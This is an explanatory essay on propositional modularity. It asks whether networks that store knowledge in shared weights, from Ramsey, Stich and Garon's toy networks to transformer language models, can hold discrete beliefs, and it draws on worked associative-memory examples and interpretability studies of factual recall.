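# Propositional modularity: can a distributed network hold separate beliefs and fragments of belief?

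## Beliefs as separate states, and networks that store everything in shared weights

Propositional modularity is the thesis that each belief is a separate state with a content that a sentence can express. A person can gain or lose one belief without changing the others, and each belief helps to cause further thoughts and actions on some occasions but not on others. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argued that ordinary talk about the mind presupposes this thesis, and that a certain kind of neural network contains nothing that fits it, because the network stores everything it has learned in one set of connection strengths. They concluded that if human memory works like such a network, there are no beliefs, but they took no position on whether it does.

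In 1990 the question concerned toy networks. Large language models are also trained networks and can supply an enormous number of facts, so the question now applies to systems people use every day.

### Attitudes to propositions

A proposition is what a sentence expresses. "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" are different sentences that express the same proposition. A propositional attitude is a mental state directed at a proposition. The standard way to report one is to name a subject and an attitude, followed by a clause beginning with "that". In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), Ahmed hopes that Alpha Centauri hosts intelligent life. Someone else might doubt or fear the same proposition. Believing a proposition means, roughly, taking it to be true.

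At any moment, most of what a person believes is not on their mind. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, Harry believes plaid ties are hideous but rarely thinks about it. His belief is occurrent while he is thinking about it and standing (many philosophers say "dispositional") the rest of the time. Ramsey and colleagues illustrate this by asking whether kangaroos are marsupials. Most readers have believed so for years but probably hadn't used the belief today until they read the question.

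This limits what a belief could physically be. A belief has to last through long periods of disuse, and a person has to be able to hold a very large number of beliefs at once. A fair first sketch of what propositional modularity demands is a warehouse in which each belief is a separate item that the mind fetches when it needs it. Many philosophers reject this picture and hold that to believe something is just to be disposed to act, infer and react in the right ways, whatever is going on inside.

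### Everyday psychology as a theory

People explain one another's behaviour by citing beliefs and desires, and these explanations rely on rough generalisations. For example, someone who wants something and believes that a certain action is the best way to get it will tend to take that action unless something interferes. Many philosophers regard these generalisations together as a theory, which they call folk psychology. On this view, beliefs are states that the theory posits. Nobody observes them directly, and the case for them is that they explain what people do.

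The things a theory posits can turn out not to exist. Eighteenth-century chemists explained burning by the release of a substance called phlogiston, and physicists once explained heat as an elastic fluid called caloric. Later theories included neither. Eliminativism about beliefs is the view that beliefs will also turn out not to exist.

A bad theory of belief is not enough to show that beliefs don't exist. Ptolemy was badly wrong about the planets, but nobody concludes that the planets he spoke of did not exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* gives two similar cases. When physicists came to understand light as electromagnetic radiation, they revised much of what people had thought about light but still accepted that it existed. When doctors came to understand schizophrenia and Tourette's syndrome, they dropped demons from the explanation instead of identifying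 them with something in the new theory. So an eliminativist about belief has to show that the better theory of the mind contains nothing close enough to a belief for the word to still apply.

Ramsey and colleagues admitted that philosophy of science has no general rule for how wrong a theory can be about something before we should conclude that the thing does not exist. They called the verdict "a judgment call", but they rejected the most forgiving standard. The philosopher William Lycan had written that he would give up large parts of the common-sense account of belief and still say that beliefs exist. They replied that by this standard phlogiston exists too, since we could say that it is oxygen and that the early chemists were just very wrong about it. Much of the later dispute is about where belief falls between a real thing badly described and a thing that does not exist, and the facts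 about networks alone do not settle this.

### A memory with a place for each proposition, and one without

Before neural networks became popular, most psychologists modelled memory in ways that fit the warehouse picture. Some models kept sentence-like strings in a long-term store and copied them into a small working memory for use. Others were semantic networks, in the style of Allan Collins and Ross Quillian. In the kind that Ramsey and colleagues drew, each proposition has a node, with labelled links to the concepts it involves. The node for "cats have paws" links to the concepts of cats and paws. A question starts activation spreading through the links, and psychologists can predict how quickly and accurately people will answer if they make some assumptions about how it spreads.

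Ramsey, Stich and Garon drew a small semantic network twice, the second time with one proposition missing. Only that proposition's node and its links were gone. One can also ask which propositions a particular search through the network activated. A search might well end without reaching the node for "cats have paws".

Connectionists instead model the mind with networks of simple units. Smolensky (1988) described the usual design in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*. Each unit has a number called its activation, and each connection between two units has a number called its weight. One unit's influence on the next is its activation multiplied by the weight of their connection. A unit adds up the influences that reach it, often with a constant of its own called a bias, and computes its activation from the total. Some units receive the input, others give the output, and there are usually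 hidden units between them.

The weights are normally set by a training procedure, not by hand. The procedure runs examples through the network, compares each output with the right answer, and adjusts the weights and biases slightly to reduce the error. After many rounds the outputs are mostly correct. The activations change with every input, but the weights and biases stay fixed after training, which is why connectionists usually regard the weights and biases as holding the system's knowledge. Ramsey and colleagues trained their two networks this way to sort propositions such as "dogs have fur" into true and false. Someone who inspects one of these networks will find a few dozen numbers, but no node for dogs having fur.

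### Spread out is not the same as shared

Connectionists often call this sort of memory "distributed", a word that covers two distinct properties. The philosopher Tim van Gelder separated them in 1991, and LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations* is based mainly on his analysis. A representation is *extended* if it takes up many units or weights, and several representations are *superposed* if they all use the same units or weights.

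An item can be spread over many storage locations without sharing any of them with other items. A word processor may scatter the parts of one sentence across a computer's memory, yet each address holds part of that sentence only, so a programmer who knew the addresses could erase it and leave the rest of the document alone. From here on, *distributed storage* means storage that spreads each item over many weights, and *superposed storage* means storage in which the same weights hold many items. *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism* (Stich, 1994) describes superposed storage in networks where many of the units and weights that help to recognise one pattern also help to recognise many others.

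Distribution alone is no threat to separate beliefs, as the word processor shows. Sharing is the property that might be. It also comes in degrees, as van Gelder noted, since a network may use some of its weights for nearly everything and others for only a few items. (Researchers who study the insides of language models use "superposition" for something related, the packing of more features into a layer's activations than the layer has dimensions. That concerns passing activations, and the sharing at issue here concerns lasting weights.)

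### A memory with four weights

A very small memory is enough to show superposed storage at work. It has four weights and one output. A fact consists of a *key*, which is a list of four numbers standing for a question, and a *value*, a single number standing for the answer. To store a fact, multiply its key by its value and add the result to the weights:

w = v₁k₁ + v₂k₂ + v₃k₃

To recall a fact, present a cue, multiply each number in the cue by the corresponding weight, and add up the four products. The result is the dot product of w with the cue. Let the three keys be

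k₁ = ½(1, 1, 1, 1)
k₂ = ½(1, −1, 1, −1)
k₃ = ½(1, 1, −1, −1)

and let each have the value 1. They could stand for the questions whether dogs have fur, whether cats have paws and whether fish have fins, with 1 for "yes". Adding the keys gives the weights:

w = ½(3, 1, 1, −1)

Each key now gets its value back, and a fourth key that nobody stored, ½(1, −1, −1, 1), gets nothing:

w · k₁ = ¼(3 + 1 + 1 − 1) = 1
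w · k₂ = ¼(3 − 1 + 1 + 1) = 1
w · k₃ = ¼(3 + 1 − 1 + 1) = 1
w · ½(1, −1, −1, 1) = ¼(3 − 1 − 1 − 1) = 0

The reason is easier to see with the sum written out. For any cue k,

w · k = v₁(k₁ · k) + v₂(k₂ · k) + v₃(k₃ · k)

so the output is a mixture of the stored values, each in proportion to how well its key matches the cue. The dot product of each key with itself is 1 and with any of the others 0. Keys with a dot product of 0 are *orthogonal*, and orthogonal keys do not disturb one another. Apart from the factor of ½, these are the same four patterns that illustrate orthogonality in *Learning in PDP Models*, a handbook chapter on parallel distributed processing (an older name for connectionism). The storage rule is old as well. It is a version of the Hebb rule, after the psychologist Donald Hebb, which strengthens a connection when the units at both ends are active together. Under that rule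 the weights for a whole set of patterns are simply the sum of the weights for each.

Error-driven training would have produced the same weights here. If all weights start at zero, presenting k₁ gives an output of 0 and an error of 1, so a full-size correction adds exactly k₁ to the weights. The next key is orthogonal to the first, so its output is also 0 and the correction adds exactly k₂, and so on. When keys overlap, the two methods produce different weights, and error correction does better.

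The table shows what each fact contributed to each weight.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact 1 | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Fact 2 | ½ | −½ | ½ | −½ |
| Fact 3 | ½ | ½ | −½ | −½ |
| Stored total | 1½ | ½ | ½ | −½ |

No weight belongs to one fact. Every fact has put a half, positive or negative, into every weight, and the memory keeps only the bottom row. Setting the first weight to zero makes this vivid: the answers to all three stored questions fall from 1 to ¼, and the unused key, which used to return 0, now returns −¾. Damage to one weight is damage to everything. (Subtracting a whole row of the table is another matter, and takes out one fact cleanly.)

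One also cannot tell from the four totals how many facts went into them, because a single fact with the key w/√3 and the value √3 would have left exactly the same weights. To say which facts the memory holds, one needs to know which cues count as questions.

Whether facts share weights depends on the keys, not the rule. With the keys (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0), the same procedure gives w = (1, 1, 1, 0), and each fact has its own weight. With two keys that each cover a separate pair of weights, the facts are distributed but not superposed. All these memories give perfect answers to their stored questions, so those answers alone are not enough to tell which kind of storage a memory uses.

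Orthogonal keys are convenient, but four weights allow only four of them. A cue that overlaps several keys retrieves part of what is stored under each. For example, flipping the sign of the last number in k₁ gives a cue that overlaps each of the three stored keys by ½. The memory then returns 1½, which is more than it returns for any of the stored keys themselves.

### Transformers in outline

Nearly all current language models are transformers. The next few paragraphs largely follow the short description for philosophers in Millière and Buckner's *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026). A program first cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The model then assigns each token a vector, a long list of numbers that starts out the same wherever the token occurs. A stack of layers then adapts each vector to its context.

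Two kinds of component process the tokens' vectors. One of them, *attention*, moves information between tokens. For each token, it computes a weighted mixture of information from other tokens, giving the most relevant ones the largest weights. In a model that generates text, the mixture draws only on that token and the ones before it. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention can bring information about "class" into the vector for "it". Each layer has several attention heads that run in parallel and can track different relationships.

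*Feed-forward layers* work on one token's vector at a time. Such a layer multiplies the vector by a matrix of weights, applies a simple function σ to each of the resulting numbers, and multiplies by a second matrix. In the notation of *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* (2026), its output for a vector x is

f(x) = v₁σ(k₁ · x) + v₂σ(k₂ · x) + …

where the keys are the rows of the first matrix. Without σ, and with single numbers for values, this is the four-weight memory's recall formula. The function σ can play down weak matches, which reduces the interference that overlapping keys cause. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, treat attention's matrices in a similar spirit, as sums with one term for each stored association. Each row of such a matrix is a memory like the one above, supplying one number of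 the answer. Theirs is a mathematical model of shallow transformers on an artificial task, and how far it fits large models is a further question.

Attention and feed-forward layers add their output to the token's vector rather than replacing it. Researchers call this running total the *residual stream*. Later layers can use whatever earlier layers added to it.

A language model is first trained to predict the next token in a text. It assigns a probability to every possible token, and an algorithm adjusts its weights to make the actual next token more probable. Given "To be or not to", a trained model puts most of its probability on "be". Developers repeat these adjustments over what may be trillions of words, then train the model further on example conversations and human rankings of its answers so that it acts as an assistant instead of only completing text.

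In ordinary use, a model's weights stay fixed after training, and a prompt changes only the activations. When asked what year George Washington was born, a model can answer "1732" even though the prompt doesn't contain the date. Before the question arrived, no activation pattern existed that could hold the date, so if the model has anything like a standing belief about Washington's birth, that belief must be in the weights.

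## The argument of Ramsey, Stich and Garon

Ramsey and colleagues argued that if human memory works like a certain kind of network, there are no beliefs. They thought it too early to tell whether memory does work this way. They pointed out that anyone who is sure that people have beliefs can use the same argument to conclude that it does not. They therefore expected Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, two leading critics of connectionism, to welcome the argument.

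### Where the argument came from

Bogdan, in *The Architectural Nonchalance of Commonsense Psychology*, traces propositional modularity to Stich's 1983 book *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science*. There Stich called a memory modular to the extent that some more or less separable part of it plays the central role in the events that typically lead a person to utter a given sentence. His account of belief reports depended on there being such parts. On that account, a speaker who says that Mary believes snow is white is saying that she is in a state similar to the one that would normally lie behind the speaker's own utterance of "snow is white". If no one part of the speaker's memory plays that role, there is nothing to compare Mary's state with. Stich already had possible examples of non-modular memory from Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, who had suggested that meaning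 might emerge only from large webs of structure whose parts mean nothing by themselves.

Five years later Stich applied the idea to neural networks in *From connectionism to eliminativism*, a short commentary on Smolensky's 1988 article. Suppose someone believes that the hippie touched the debutante, then comes to think that he did not. A model that stores sentences can make this change by adding a "not" to one stored string. A network has to be retrained until it answers no instead of yes, which readjusts weights all over the network. Stich argued that there will generally be no identifiable group of elements that represents the proposition both before and after retraining. He concluded that if networks outperform symbolic models of the mind, the mental symbols in those models do not exist. He left everyday beliefs "for another occasion" and took them up in the 1990 paper with Ramsey and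 Garon.

Ramsey and colleagues distinguished two kinds of theory change. A change is *ontologically conservative* if the new theory keeps the old theory's entities, as Copernicus kept the planets, or reduces them to its own, as physicists reduced temperature to the average kinetic energy of molecules. It is *ontologically radical* if the new theory does neither. Abandoning caloric was a radical change, because the motion of molecules is nothing like the "exquisitely elastic" fluid Lavoisier had described.

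Stich recounts that caloric theory supported a sophisticated research programme with increasingly accurate predictions, and that Sadi Carnot still relied on it when he formulated the second law of thermodynamics. So a long record of successful prediction does not guarantee that later science will keep the entities a theory posits. This matters for beliefs because one of the main reasons for thinking they exist is how well people predict one another by citing them.

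### What common sense requires of a belief

Ramsey, Stich and Garon define propositional modularity as the claims that propositional attitudes are functionally discrete, are semantically interpretable, and help cause other attitudes and ultimately behaviour. They support each claim with examples of how people ordinarily talk.

Suppose Henry wakes from a nap and has forgotten that the car keys are in the refrigerator, but has forgotten nothing else. This makes sense to anyone who hears it, which suggests that common sense treats beliefs as things a person can gain or lose one at a time. Even so, a single belief may need a large background of others, since someone who knew nothing of cars, keys or refrigerators could not have the belief Henry lost. Gaining that belief may also bring others along, for example that the keys are not in his jacket. But it may not, since a person can know that the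 keys are in the refrigerator and go on searching the bedroom.

People probably do not lose beliefs strictly one at a time. Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, pointed out that if Henry forgets that he has unplugged the phone, he also forgets that he has unplugged something, which common sense counts as a separate belief. She treated this as a qualification and still granted that common sense is committed to something like propositional modularity. The qualification matters little, because Henry can lose a few related beliefs about the keys and keep everything he believes about kangaroos.

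Semantic interpretability means that a belief has a content, and common sense uses that content to predict what the belief will do. For example, people who see a dog nearby typically come to believe that there is a dog nearby. Someone who believes that snow in the mountains will delay the train, and then learns that it has snowed there, will typically conclude that the train will be late. These generalisations pick out beliefs only by their contents, not by where in the head they are or what they are made of.

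The causal claim matters most for networks. Alice wants to send some e-mail and believes she can do so from her office. She also wants to talk to her research assistant and believes he will be there. She goes to the office. According to common sense, either pair of attitudes might have caused her to go, or both might have. Perhaps she went only because she wanted to see her assistant, although her wish to send e-mail would have been enough to get her there if he had been away.

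Inspector Clouseau's case is similar but involves an inference instead of an action. The butler says that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the morning train is out of service. Either belief, together with ordinary background knowledge, would lead him to conclude that the butler is lying. According to common sense, when he draws that conclusion, he draws it from the belief about the hotel, the belief about the train, or both, and there is usually a fact about which of these happened.

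Alice's and Clouseau's stories require more of a memory than Henry's does. A memory could allow its owner to lose one belief at a time and still use its entire contents in every inference. Such a memory could account for Henry's case but not Clouseau's, which requires that one belief play no part in an inference while the other does. An observer can't tell from their behavior which attitude was responsible, because Alice walks to the same office and Clouseau accuses the same butler either way. If there is a fact about which one it was, it is presumably a fact about what happened inside them, so a claim about everyday talk bears on the design of a memory.

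It is debatable how much propositional modularity requires of a system's design, and Bogdan distinguishes a weak reading from stronger ones. On the weak reading, some machinery must produce discrete, contentful, causally active states, in the way that paper transactions can carry out an exchange of money. The machinery need not be divided into pieces that match those states, as a stronger reading requires. Connectionist models threaten only the stronger reading, and Bogdan denies that anyone has shown that common sense is committed to it.

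### Which networks the argument is about

Many networks are compatible with propositional modularity. If one unit stands for being a dog and another for having fur, a strong positive connection between them could count as the network's record that dogs have fur. A researcher could remove that record by cutting the connection. Ramsey and colleagues therefore restrict their claim to models that meet three conditions.

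Ramsey, Stich and Garon require the model's storage to be widely distributed, meaning that nobody can isolate the representation of a particular proposition among the units, weights and biases. Their description also requires the storage to be superposed. A practical sign of such storage, which they take from Smolensky, is that the network's builder often cannot trace a mistake to any particular part.

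The model must also be *subsymbolic*, Smolensky's term for a network whose individual hidden units do not stand for anything in particular. Such a network has no unit for dogs or for fur, but one can still say that the network as a whole encodes a set of propositions.

Finally, the model's builders must offer it as a psychological theory. Ramsey and colleagues target networks that compete with semantic networks and sentence stores at the same level of explanation, so that if one is right the other is wrong. They set aside networks that some connectionists regard as accounts of how the brain implements a psychological process that another theory describes. Such an account does not compete with that theory, just as a quantum-mechanical description of a thinking brain would describe what memory is made of without competing with any theory of memory.

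The argument depends heavily on the first and last of these conditions. The requirement on storage comes close to assuming the conclusion, since it limits the argument to networks in which nobody can find separate representations of propositions. A network in which somebody did find them would simply be excluded. The argument therefore needs evidence that such networks exist and that some of them are plausible models of memory. The requirement on level gives defenders of beliefs an obvious reply, which is to accept every fact about a network but say that it describes only the implementation. Ramsey and colleagues admitted that the notion of a level of explanation was far from clear.

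### Network A and Network B

Ramsey, Stich and Garon built Network A to show that the class has members. It has 16 input units, 4 hidden units and 1 output unit. Every input connects to every hidden unit, which takes 64 weights, and the hidden units connect to the output through 4 more. Each hidden unit and the output also has a bias, so the network's whole memory consists of 73 numbers.

The network receives each proposition as a string of sixteen 0s and 1s. The first eight digits give the animal: 11000011 for dogs, 11001100 for cats and 11110000 for fish. The last eight give the attribute. The table shows the attributes, their codes and each proposition's truth value in training. A dash marks a combination that Ramsey and colleagues left out of the training.

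| Attribute | Code | Dogs | Cats | Fish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| scales | 00110000 | false | – | true |
| fins | 00001100 | false | false | true |
| gills | 00000011 | – | false | true |
| fur | 00001111 | true | true | – |
| paws | 00110011 | true | true | – |
| legs | 00111100 | true | – | false |
| fleas | 00111111 | true | true | false |

That makes sixteen propositions, ten true and six false. An output close to 1 counted as "true" and an output close to 0 as "false". Ramsey, Stich and Garon trained the network with backpropagation, the standard form of error-driven training, until it consistently gave more than 0.9 for every true proposition and less than 0.1 for every false one.

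The network then gave sensible answers to propositions outside its training set. It classified "cats have legs" as true and "cats have scales" as false, so it had done more than memorise sixteen answers.

In one clear sense, Network A stores the information that dogs have fur, because it answers correctly when given that proposition. A semantic network could do the same, but a search of a semantic network reaches the nodes for some propositions and not others. In Network A, every answer involves many weights, biases and hidden units, and the same ones are involved in many different answers. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that it "simply makes no sense" to ask whether the representation of a particular proposition played a causal role.

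Ramsey, Stich and Garon trained Network B in the same way as Network A, on the same sixteen propositions plus one more, "fish have eggs", which was true and had the attribute code 11001000. In a semantic network, the extra proposition would be an extra node. The differences between Network A and Network B were many and widespread, and no identifiable part of Network B corresponded to the added proposition.

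### What the demonstration leaves open

The comparison of the two networks is weaker evidence than it looks. Backpropagation normally starts from random weights, so two runs will usually end with different weights throughout, even if the training propositions are the same. Differences between two separately trained networks therefore do not show what the seventeenth proposition contributed. A better test would be to train the finished Network A further on "fish have eggs" and record how much each weight changed. Stich had described this kind of change in his example of the hippie and the debutante.

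The codes also contain a pattern that makes the task easier than learning sixteen separate facts. The codes for scales, fins and gills each have two 1s, and those for the other attributes in the table have four or six. In the training set, fish have the attributes with two 1s, and dogs and cats have those with more. This one rule gives the right answer for all sixteen propositions. It also gives the right answers for the new propositions about cats having legs and cats having scales, so the network's success on them may reflect the coding more than any knowledge of animals.

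A network could follow the rule with only two hidden units. One would come on for a dog or cat paired with an attribute that has four or more 1s, and the other for a fish paired with an attribute that has three or fewer. The output would be "true" if either was on. This network would also get "fish have eggs" right, because the code for eggs has three 1s. One could state the meaning of each hidden unit in a sentence, so the task does not force a network to be subsymbolic. One would have to examine Network A's weights to tell whether its four hidden units settled on something similar, because its correct answers are not enough to show this.

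This limits which kinds of memory Network A can model. A network that follows one rule about sixteen propositions does not need sixteen separate representations, so their absence would be no surprise. But most of what people remember, such as the year of Washington's birth or the place where Henry left his keys, cannot be derived from a rule, and a memory that can supply such facts has to hold each of them somehow. A network that learned many arbitrary facts and still kept no separate representation of any of them would be a more telling case.

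Network B even contains a small exception to shared storage. The code for eggs begins with 11, while every other attribute code begins with 00, so the ninth and tenth input units are active only for "fish have eggs" in the training set. Backpropagation changes a weight in proportion to the activation that passes into it. If a 0 in the code means zero activation, then only that proposition, the seventeenth, trained the eight weights leading from those two units, and a researcher could set all eight to zero without affecting the other sixteen answers. These weights are not a separate belief that fish have eggs, since the network also uses shared weights to answer that question and might still answer correctly without the eight. The exception would disappear under a different choice of code, but it goes against the claim that every weight helps to encode many propositions.

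### The argument step by step

With the networks in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. Common-sense psychology takes beliefs to be functionally discrete, semantically interpretable states that help to cause other attitudes and behaviour.
2. It therefore assumes that there is usually a definite answer to the question whether a particular belief played a part in a particular inference or action.
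3. In a network of the target kind, no distinct part represents any one proposition, and each answer depends on many weights that also help to store other propositions.
4. So it makes no sense to ask whether the representation of one proposition played a part in a given computation.
5. So the network contains nothing with which a belief could plausibly be identified.
6. If such networks are the best account of human memory, the change from common-sense psychology to that account is ontologically radical, and there are no beliefs.

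In *Do True Believers Exist?*, Stich later reduced the argument to two premises, one about common sense and one about networks. Following the philosopher Andy Clark, he called the assumption in step 2 the *principle of individual efficacy*. Steps 1 and 2 concern what people ordinarily suppose, and a philosopher who thinks that having a belief is only behaving in the right ways will reject them. Step 3 holds for the target networks more or less by definition.

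The argument depends most on step 4, but Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) offer little support for it beyond a description of how Network A works. Egan rejected this step on the ground that a representation might have effects without being a separate part. Forster and Saidel (1994) offered a counterexample to it in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*.

Step 6 relies on the judgment that a network of shared weights differs from a store of beliefs as deeply as moving molecules differ from caloric. Smolensky had preferred a less radical comparison, to the change from classical to quantum mechanics. Ramsey and colleagues objected that this might beg the question, since that change was arguably conservative. Their own comparison is open to the same objection unless steps 4 and 5 have already succeeded. Stich later came to doubt that errors in common-sense psychology could ever show that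 beliefs do not exist.

The paper's second argument is that many different networks could store the information that dogs have fur, but they share no feature, in connectionist terms, that would make "believes that dogs have fur" a projectable predicate (one fit for use in lawlike generalisations).

### Objections and replies

Ramsey and colleagues presented the argument to several audiences before publishing it, and they answered the objections they found most interesting. They answered some with arguments, and for others they left it to the critic to produce something better.

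Several critics complained that Networks A and B were toys. Daniel Dennett was among those who doubted that a network which could learn fifteen or twenty propositions would ever learn thousands. Others said that such networks could not generalise, or could not learn as people do. Henry will remember where the keys are after being told once, whereas a network needs extensive retraining to learn a new proposition. Ramsey and colleagues answered the complaint about generalising by citing the correct answers about cats' legs and scales, but the pattern in the codes makes this weak evidence. They said that connectionists had responses to the other complaints too, but did not give them.

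Instead they fell back on the conditional form of their thesis. A conditional with a false "if" part is true, so if connectionist models of memory fail, they "win by default". This is logically correct but a poor defence, because a conditional that is true for that reason has no bearing on whether shared storage conflicts with belief. Networks now supply enormous numbers of facts, so the doubt about scale no longer protects beliefs from the argument. The complaint about Henry partly supports their case, because a memory that cannot take in one fact by itself is already unlike the memory that common sense describes.

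Other critics suggested that a network might store each proposition discretely in a hidden code that isn't evident from its weights, like the word processor with its scattered sentences. Ramsey and colleagues conceded that they had no argument that came close to ruling this out, and that discovering such a code would seriously undermine their position. But they replied that critics have to show that a hidden code is likely, not merely possible.

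This reply only shifts the burden of proof. That was reasonable in 1990, since nobody had given a reason to expect a hidden code in these networks. But it makes the conclusion about any actual network provisional until someone examines the network's internals. The four-weight memory described earlier shows that a hidden code is not far-fetched. Each fact contributes to every weight, yet subtracting its contribution removes that fact and no other, and a person who saw only the four totals would have no reason to suspect this.

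Some critics proposed that a belief might be a pattern of activation across the network's hidden units. When Network A receives "dogs have fur", for example, its four hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12, which fix a point in a four-dimensional space. Each proposition has its own point. Ramsey and colleagues replied that people hold a great many beliefs at once and can keep them for years without using them. Because an activation pattern exists only while the network is processing the relevant input, and a network has at most one such pattern at a time, they concluded that standing beliefs cannot be activation patterns.

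The argument succeeds against the proposal as a theory of standing belief. Another reason to reject the proposal is that Network A also produces a pattern of hidden activations for "cats have gills", which it classifies as false. Having the pattern for a proposition is therefore closer to considering the proposition than to believing it. Activations could still have a more limited role, as what happens when a standing belief is used.

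The natural way to revise the proposal is to identify the standing belief with a disposition. A sugar cube is soluble even when there is no water nearby. Similarly, Network A is always disposed to produce a certain pattern when it receives "dogs have fur", whatever its units are doing at the moment. The philosophers Ned Block and Frank Jackson had suggested something similar. Such dispositions last, and a network can have any number of them at once, so the previous reply does not apply to them.

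Ramsey and colleagues accepted that the dispositions endure but denied that they are discrete enough to be beliefs. Clouseau may have concluded that the butler is lying from his belief about the train, his belief about the hotel, or both. He may also have reached that conclusion long ago and now be reporting an old belief. A network responding to the proposition that the butler is lying also has dispositions to respond in certain ways to the propositions about the train and the hotel. Ramsey and colleagues could make no sense of the idea that one of these further dispositions helped produce the present response while the other did not, because the same weights underlie them all.

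This reply shows that having a set of lasting dispositions is not enough for individual efficacy, and that anyone who identifies beliefs with dispositions must explain how one can be causally active while another is not. But saying that there is "no obvious way" to explain this only reports that nobody has yet done so. The claim that the dispositions are inseparable because they share their weights repeats step 4, so it cannot independently support that step.

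The Clouseau example also differs from what the networks do. Clouseau draws a conclusion from things he already believes, whereas Network A receives one complete proposition and classifies it as true or false in a single pass. It never combines two stored facts to reach a third, so nothing in it would correspond to Clouseau's inference even if it stored each of its sixteen propositions in a separate place. Testing whether shared weights rule out the difference between reasoning from the train and reasoning from the hotel would require a network that reasons from stored facts that are not in its input.

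## How transformers store facts in shared weights

Ramsey and colleagues conceded in 1990 that a network might keep its propositions separate in a code that nobody had noticed. Transformers are a much better place to look for such a code than Network A was, because they store huge numbers of facts that follow from no simple rule, and researchers can inspect every weight, change it and run the model again. Following the example of the four-weight memory, researchers can look for a way to divide the weights into overlapping parts, one for each proposition, so that subtracting one part removes one fact.

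### How a model completes a sentence about Angela Merkel

*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) uses the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which a language model completes with "German". The usual account of how the model does this, which *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) calls canonical, is as follows.

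1. In the early layers, attention brings information from the first tokens of the name to its last token. The vector there comes to represent Angela Merkel in particular.
2. Feed-forward layers add facts about her to that vector, which may include her country and profession as well as her language.
3. Attention carries information about the relation, here "mother tongue", to the end of the prompt.
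4. In later layers, attention at the end of the prompt copies the matching information from the vector at the name, and "German" becomes the most probable next word.

Since the prompt doesn't mention German, the stored fact must on this account be in the weights that do the work of step 2.

### Keys and values in a feed-forward layer

The formula given earlier for a feed-forward layer has one term, vᵢσ(kᵢ · x), for each hidden unit. Many models also add a constant b. A unit's key kᵢ determines which inputs activate it, and its value vᵢ is the vector it contributes when active. A layer typically has four times as many hidden units as x has numbers, according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

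In the four-weight memory, each term of the recall formula belonged to one fact. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) made the comparison between transformers and a memory influential, but its results are evidence against the model being a warehouse with one fact in each hidden unit.

"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" studied a 16-layer model with 4,096 hidden units in each layer. For ten randomly chosen keys per layer, the researchers collected the 25 passages of training text that activated the key most strongly and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. One key responded to text that ended partway through a range of times, such as "between 3 pm and 7", and another responded to text about television shows. These patterns are kinds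 of text, not facts about the world.

The units also worked in combination. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the units in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's total output ranked highest a word that no single unit's value ranked highest. So if a layer helps supply the fact that Merkel's mother tongue is German, it probably does so through many units that also respond to other things.

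### One fact, several layers

Later work also revised the account of where recall happens. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) compared the effects of blocking attention and feed-forward layers and found that recall in models based on Qwen, a Chinese model family, depends mostly on early attention layers. Hochman and colleagues investigated how many layers a single fact needs.

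They used two models of about eight billion parameters, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, with 2,000 prompts for each. First they looked for the earliest layer after which the vector at the name needed no further processing. They tested each layer by copying its output into all later layers at the same position and checking whether the model still answered correctly. On average, the earliest such layer was about layer 5 of 32 in Llama and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen.

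Then they tested which early layers mattered. They ran the same prompt with Bill Gates in place of Merkel, which gives the answer "English". They passed Merkel's vector directly from one chosen layer to another, and gave the layers in between the vectors from the Gates prompt. If the model still answered "German", it did not need the skipped layers. The shortest routes they found had about six steps in Llama and eight in Qwen, counting the token's starting vector as a step. A third of the routes in Llama and more than three quarters of those in Qwen skipped at least one layer.

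When Hochman and colleagues let the search continue into deeper layers, they found a different route to the same answer in about 80% of cases. They could not tell whether the models ever use these other routes in normal operation.

Hochman and colleagues concluded that models store each fact across several layers. This is plausible, but it goes a little beyond what the experiment shows, because a layer can be necessary without holding any part of the fact. As they point out, it might only put the vector into a form that a later layer can use. Even if a fact is spread over six layers, its storage need not be superposed. Each layer has millions of weights, so two facts could depend on the same layers but use different weights within them.

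### Why sharing saves weights

A better reason to expect superposed storage is that giving each fact its own hidden unit would use far more weights than necessary. In the model that Geva and colleagues studied, each unit has 2,048 weights, half in its key and half in its value. With one unit per fact, the whole model could hold only 65,536 facts. But picking one of 1,024 possible answers takes only ten bits of information, and a single weight can usually hold more than one bit.

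A larger version of the four-weight memory shows how much sharing can save. Suppose it has n weights and stores F facts with random keys, each made up of n numbers that are either 1/√n or −1/√n. Presenting the key of fact i gives

w · kᵢ = vᵢ + (the sum of vⱼ(kⱼ · kᵢ) over all other facts j)

The first term is the right answer, or *signal*. The rest is *cross-talk* from the other facts. The dot product of two random keys is usually around 1/√n in size and is as likely to be negative as positive, so the cross-talk largely cancels, leaving about √(F/n). With 10,000 weights, 1,000 facts and answers of 1 for "yes" and −1 for "no", the cross-talk is typically about 0.3. Although every fact contributes to every weight, cross-talk reverses the answer to only about one question in 1,300.

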